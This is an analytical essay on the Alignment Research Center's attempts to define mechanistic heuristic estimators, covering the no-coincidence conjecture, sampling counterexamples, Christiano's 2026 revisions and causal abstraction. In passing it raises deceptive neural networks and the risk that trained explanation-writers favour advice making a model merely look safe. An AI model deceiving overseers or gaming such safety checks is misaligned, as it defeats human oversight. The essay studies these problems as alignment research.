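Two years later, Christiano and colleagues looked for another formal property that would narrow the choice of estimators. They started from the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if you know that new evidence will raise your estimate, you should raise it now.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The property they called iterated estimation is that, whenever Π′ is a subset of Π,

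G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner estimate uses every argument in Π, and the outer estimate predicts the inner one using only the smaller set Π′. Take the earlier example of the sum of twenty digits of square roots. Once the estimator is given the digit for √101, which is 5, its estimate of the sum is 90.5. It should also predict that its estimate will be 90.5 after it is given the digit for √102. That later estimate will be 90, but the estimator doesn't yet have the digit that lowers it.

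An estimator may be able to satisfy the equation trivially. Whenever it has to estimate something of the form G(Y | Π) and already has some of the arguments in Π, it can skip the hard part of the calculation and return its current estimate of Y. The equation then holds however bad the estimator's other estimates are. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this trick would still work if the estimator also had to satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. They also raised the more practical objection that even the simplest equation one can derive from the property includes the estimator's own code, so it does little to show what the estimator should answer to an ordinary question.

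They then tried a version without the outer estimate, which they called accuracy. It replaces the estimator's opinion of its errors with its true average error over some distribution of problems. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where Y is the true value for a randomly chosen problem and X is some other number that one can calculate for that problem. If X is always 1, the equation means that the errors average zero. For any other X, it means that nobody could improve f by adding a multiple of X to it. A special rule about self-reference is no help here, because the errors are real ones.

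The difficulty is combining arguments. One of the test problems was to estimate the average product of several variables that have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables give three terms, but twenty give 654,729,075. Two arguments might each add up some of these terms. If they have no terms in common, the best combined estimate is the sum of their results. If they use the same terms, adding the results would count everything twice. So combining them requires knowing how much they overlap.

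Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Their proof turns any such formula into a pair of arguments. One has a term for each way of setting the formula's variables, and the other has a term for each way of satisfying its clauses one at a time. The terms the two arguments share correspond to settings that satisfy the whole formula. This result rules out an efficient, accurate method that multiplies each estimate by a constant and adds the results, unless many problems thought to be hard are easy. They conjectured, but did not prove, that other accurate methods are also too slow.

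Accuracy also conflicted with their judgement about what a sensible estimate looks like. For example, the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row totals give an estimate of 3 × 7 / 2 = 10.5, the column totals give 4 × 6 / 2 = 12, and the total of all the entries gives a cruder estimate of 10² / 8 = 12.5. A natural way to combine these is to correct 12.5 once for the rows and once for the columns, which gives 12.5 × (10.5/12.5) × (12/12.5) = 10.08. This method does not satisfy the accuracy equations. Linear regression does, but it gives negative estimates for some matrices that have no negative entries and so can't have a negative permanent.

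Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy as a formal version of their principle. They thought perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy was that someone has to choose the distribution of problems, and the choice seems arbitrary. They still expected a good estimator to satisfy some formal version of the principle, but had no satisfactory version to suggest.

The researchers did respectable work in stating precise candidates for the principle and finding precise faults in them. But this work was not really about what "mechanistic" means. Sampling has an average error of zero, so it passes the simplest accuracy test, and even a perfect version of the principle might still have allowed sampling.

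### A conjecture that avoids the word

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took a different approach and looked for a precise problem that could stand in for the vague one. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why.

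ARC had tried to express a similar idea in 2022. Christiano and colleagues called an estimator "sound" if it never ends up rating a true statement as impossible once it has been given all the relevant arguments. But an estimator that always follows the longest argument is sound, and one that uses a long run of examples as evidence probably is too. Soundness was interesting only for "deductive" estimators, and nobody could define "deductive".

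The 2025 conjecture avoids the word by using a problem on which sampling seems to be useless. It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

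1. For every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, for which V outputs 1.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

ARC suggests building the random circuits from n² layers of randomly chosen three-bit gates. These circuits should behave much like random shuffles of all the possible inputs, which makes P(C) an outrageous coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 to do so. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

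ARC arrived at this version after finding faults in two others. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept it if they all gave 1. Many deep random circuits also give the same output on every input, so the property wasn't surprising. ARC then considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, because all zeros is such a rare output, but many random circuits were still constant, which reversible circuits can't be.

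V doesn't have to be right about every circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Someone who knows only this would give it about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. ARC thinks V should accept if the advice points out the untouched bits, although most circuits of this kind lack the property. This makes the advice more like a heuristic argument than a proof. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The exact threshold of 99 per cent may not matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

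In 2026 ARC's Michael Winer still presented the no-coincidence principle as something ARC believes, but the formal conjecture could take a long time to prove or refute. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. As long as the property is as rare as ARC expects, refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, because if NP = coNP there is a V that makes no mistakes.

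This weakens an otherwise unusually good commitment. ARC wrote that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. Critics of informal targets have asked for such a commitment, but they can't use it as a milestone if they first have to prove that P ≠ NP. A particular V would be easier to test. ARC thinks it is realistic to find one that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does. Anyone could then attack V by looking for advice that makes it accept ordinary random circuits, or for a circuit that has the property but that no known advice makes V accept.

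Even with a successful V, we might not know what "mechanistic" means. ARC concedes that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, and that some clever form of sampling might make the conjecture trivial. It thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make the conjecture true than false. The conjecture is about circuits, and doesn't by itself imply anything about trained networks. A version for networks would need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise coincidences would not be surprising. Very wide random networks have this property if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU doesn't average zero unless one subtracts about 0.4 from it.

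### Simple definitions and their counterexamples

Forbidding randomness is not enough to exclude sampling, as Christiano and colleagues explained in 2022. A program can run the circuit on f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, where f is a function complicated enough for its values to look random, and average the results. This program gives the same answer every time, and cryptographers strongly believe that for some functions the answer would be as good as a sampler's on every circuit. But the program explains the circuit's behavior no better than sampling does.

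The quick test that ARC offered in 2025 closes this gap by forbidding "any random or pseudorandom sampling", but it excludes too much. In Winer's example, each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to −20. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated average of −0.02, and dividing by 2³⁰ gives about −0.00000002. The true average is within 0.0001 of zero, so the second estimate, which infers nothing about the unchecked numbers from the sample, is much better. The test excludes this estimate, yet ARC counts it as mechanistic because randomness only decided which numbers to check.

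That estimate depends on two other assumptions, that the scores average about zero and that knowing one score doesn't help predict another. According to Winer, mathematicians had already proved the first, and the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November 2026. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis limits how far the total can stray from zero, which is what the estimate needs. The scores are still not independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor and so always reverses its score. For example, 12 scores −1, so 24 must score +1.

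An estimator that uses this fact infers something about an unseen number from a seen one, and ARC would surely allow it, because the connection has a reason. By 2026 ARC had replaced the quick test with its rule about unseen behaviour, which was an improvement. The rule gives the right answer about the disguised sampler, Winer's estimate and the doubled numbers. But it applies to an algorithm's assumptions, and a program's code lists only its operations. A default score of zero is also an assumption about unseen numbers. Someone still has to explain, in terms that a program could check, why a default is allowed and an extrapolation is not.

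Another remark from 2022 suggests defining an estimator as mechanistic if obfuscation makes it worse, but this definition would exclude an estimator that ARC accepts. Obfuscating a circuit means rewriting it so that nobody can see how it works. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a sampler does equally well on an obfuscated circuit, whereas a short proof about the circuit would have to undo the obfuscation. Winer's estimator, which ARC accepts, only runs the scoring function on chosen numbers and adds up the results, so obfuscating that function would make no difference to it.

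Winer also describes mechanistic estimation as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. The pieces must be both simple and "subjectively" uncorrelated, which means roughly that a clever gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between them. Simplicity alone isn't enough because a network of neurons can be deceptive even though a single neuron can't. Winer suspects that being subjectively uncorrelated is a much weaker property than the rule about unseen behaviour. It also replaces one undefined idea with another, although a definition could at least quantify "limited computing power".

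ARC has changed how it words the concept but still reaches the same verdict on examples. The 2022 paper describes a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms in which 1,000 random terms all equal 7, and its deductive estimator counts only the terms it has seen. In 2025 ARC gave the same verdict on a function that returned 1 on a hundred inputs, and in 2026 Winer gave it on the prime factors. This is some evidence that ARC's researchers have had one concept all along and are getting better at describing it. The evidence would be stronger if the three cases were less alike. None of them involves a trained network, where it is much harder to say what the estimator has seen.

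### Christiano's revisions in 2026

Paul Christiano described two larger changes in 2026, in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The first was about which facts need an explanation. A year earlier, ARC had expected to accept some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano called this scary, because if the value of a queen can go unexplained, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't go unexplained too.

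ARC now thinks it must explain everything in a purely computational system. If a chess program is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to calculate that figure more accurately than by playing a number of games. The estimator can take facts as given only if they are in data from an unknown source, such as text people have written.

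The other change was to make computing time part of the estimator. ARC used to imagine a single estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X given an argument π. It now imagines a family of estimators Gₘ(X | π), one for each computing budget m. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation π, also with roughly a trillion parameters, that helps with all typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of explanation.

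An example from ARC's 2025 post illustrates what the budget is for. A circuit reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to return 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49 per cent, which is a coincidence. An estimator with a large enough budget finds that figure by checking all 1,024 settings. One with a smaller budget checks as many as it can and assumes the circuit returns 1 for half of the rest.

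David Matolcsi had thought that ARC would need to solve the problem of how to choose what an explanation of limited size should cover. Christiano now thinks that ARC can mostly avoid this problem. The explanation covers the structure that training created and leaves out the endless unimportant details, which the estimator works out when a question requires them. ARC still faces a version of the problem with real-world data, where it has to decide which facts to learn.

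### Sharpening the goal or moving it

Compared with 2022, some of ARC's goal has become more exact, and some of it has gone.

| | Heuristic estimator, 2022 | Family of estimators, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimator reads | Any set of arguments about a quantity | One explanation of the network, with a little extra for very specific questions |
| What makes it good | Six properties, two of them informal | Typical errors no larger than a sampler's |
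| Computing time | "Efficient" | A stated budget |
| Misleading arguments | It should withstand them | No requirement, as long as good advice exists |
| What separates it from a sampler | It is "deductive", which has no definition | It is "mechanistic", which has no definition |

Handling misleading arguments was a large part of the original problem, and in 2024 Christiano and colleagues still considered it one of the main obstacles. If an argument adds up only the positive terms in a sum, should the estimator return that total or detect the omission? The matching sampling principle avoids this question because it only requires that some good advice exists. ARC may face the question again when it trains a program to write the advice, since training could favour advice that makes a model look safe.

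So a critic could fairly say that ARC set aside a hard problem for one on which it could make progress. But ARC also made its goal harder by deciding to explain every computational fact. If it fails on a chess program, it can no longer say that the value of a queen was a brute fact, and people who change a goal to protect it from failure seldom rule out such excuses. The computing budget also makes the goal harder, because an estimator that would get the right answer only after an unlimited search no longer counts as a success.

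The last row of the table is the least encouraging. ARC has made the requirements around the word "mechanistic" much more exact and has a better rule of thumb than it had in 2025, but outsiders still have no test that distinguishes a mechanistic estimator from a sampler. Most of the gain in precision has come from setting up problems so that less depends on what the word means.

ARC also has to define a new boundary between learning about data and testing the model. Christiano calls the conceptual line "pretty clear" but says drawing it will still take real work. ARC plans to prefer simple facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of a model can store it. The claim that a model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC thinks no reasonable learning method would learn it as a fact about the data.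 This is a plausible answer to one of Matolcsi's main worries, but ARC has not tested it and plans to wait until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

### A precise definition that allowed too much

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already have an exact definition of a related idea. Causal abstraction specifies when a network counts as carrying out a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map, a function that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes the activity and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

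Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate total is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate total is 9. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity that is supposed to hold the intermediate total with the matching activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network works as proposed, it should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

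Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions one can map any network to any algorithm. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the network's activity and do the algorithm's work itself. They also tried this on language models with random weights, using the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task, but with flexible enough maps they passed the swapping test 100 per cent of the time.

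In practice, most researchers use only linear maps, which prevents the worst of this problem. But causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and a network may well store information that no linear map can recover. Researchers then have to decide how complicated a map can be before the map itself performs the computation they attribute to the network, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide.

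ARC has met the same kind of loophole more than once, when advice could contain the answer or an estimator could treat questions about itself as a special case. It responded by limiting the length of the advice, choosing questions at random and setting a computing budget. These limits give the matching sampling principle some protection that unrestricted causal abstraction lacks. But causal abstraction was defined precisely enough that, within a few years of its becoming popular, outsiders could prove it allowed too much. Nobody can test ARC's concept of a mechanistic estimate in this way until ARC proposes a definition of "mechanistic".

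### Signs of convergence

The most convincing sign that the concept has become more precise would be two definitions that start from different ideas and agree about which algorithms are mechanistic. One might be based on how much an estimate changes when a single term changes, and the other on what a gambler with a fixed amount of computation would treat as unrelated. Agreement of this kind didn't convince Gödel about computability, but it would be stronger evidence than ARC has now, particularly if people outside ARC had written one of the definitions.

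ARC could also publish its verdicts on difficult cases before anyone has a definition, starting with the hard-to-classify entries in its contest. If a later definition matched those verdicts without having been fitted to them, that would suggest that ARC's researchers had been tracking something real. It would be better still if someone used a precise property shared by all mechanistic estimators to refute the matching sampling principle, since that would be the first theorem to rely on the concept.

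The clearest sign of drift would be ARC widening its exemption for data. ARC allows sampling to learn about the world but not about the model, so if progress stalled, its researchers would be tempted to reclassify awkward facts about a model as facts about its data. If ARC again accepted the value of a queen as a brute fact, the goal would be back where it was in 2025.
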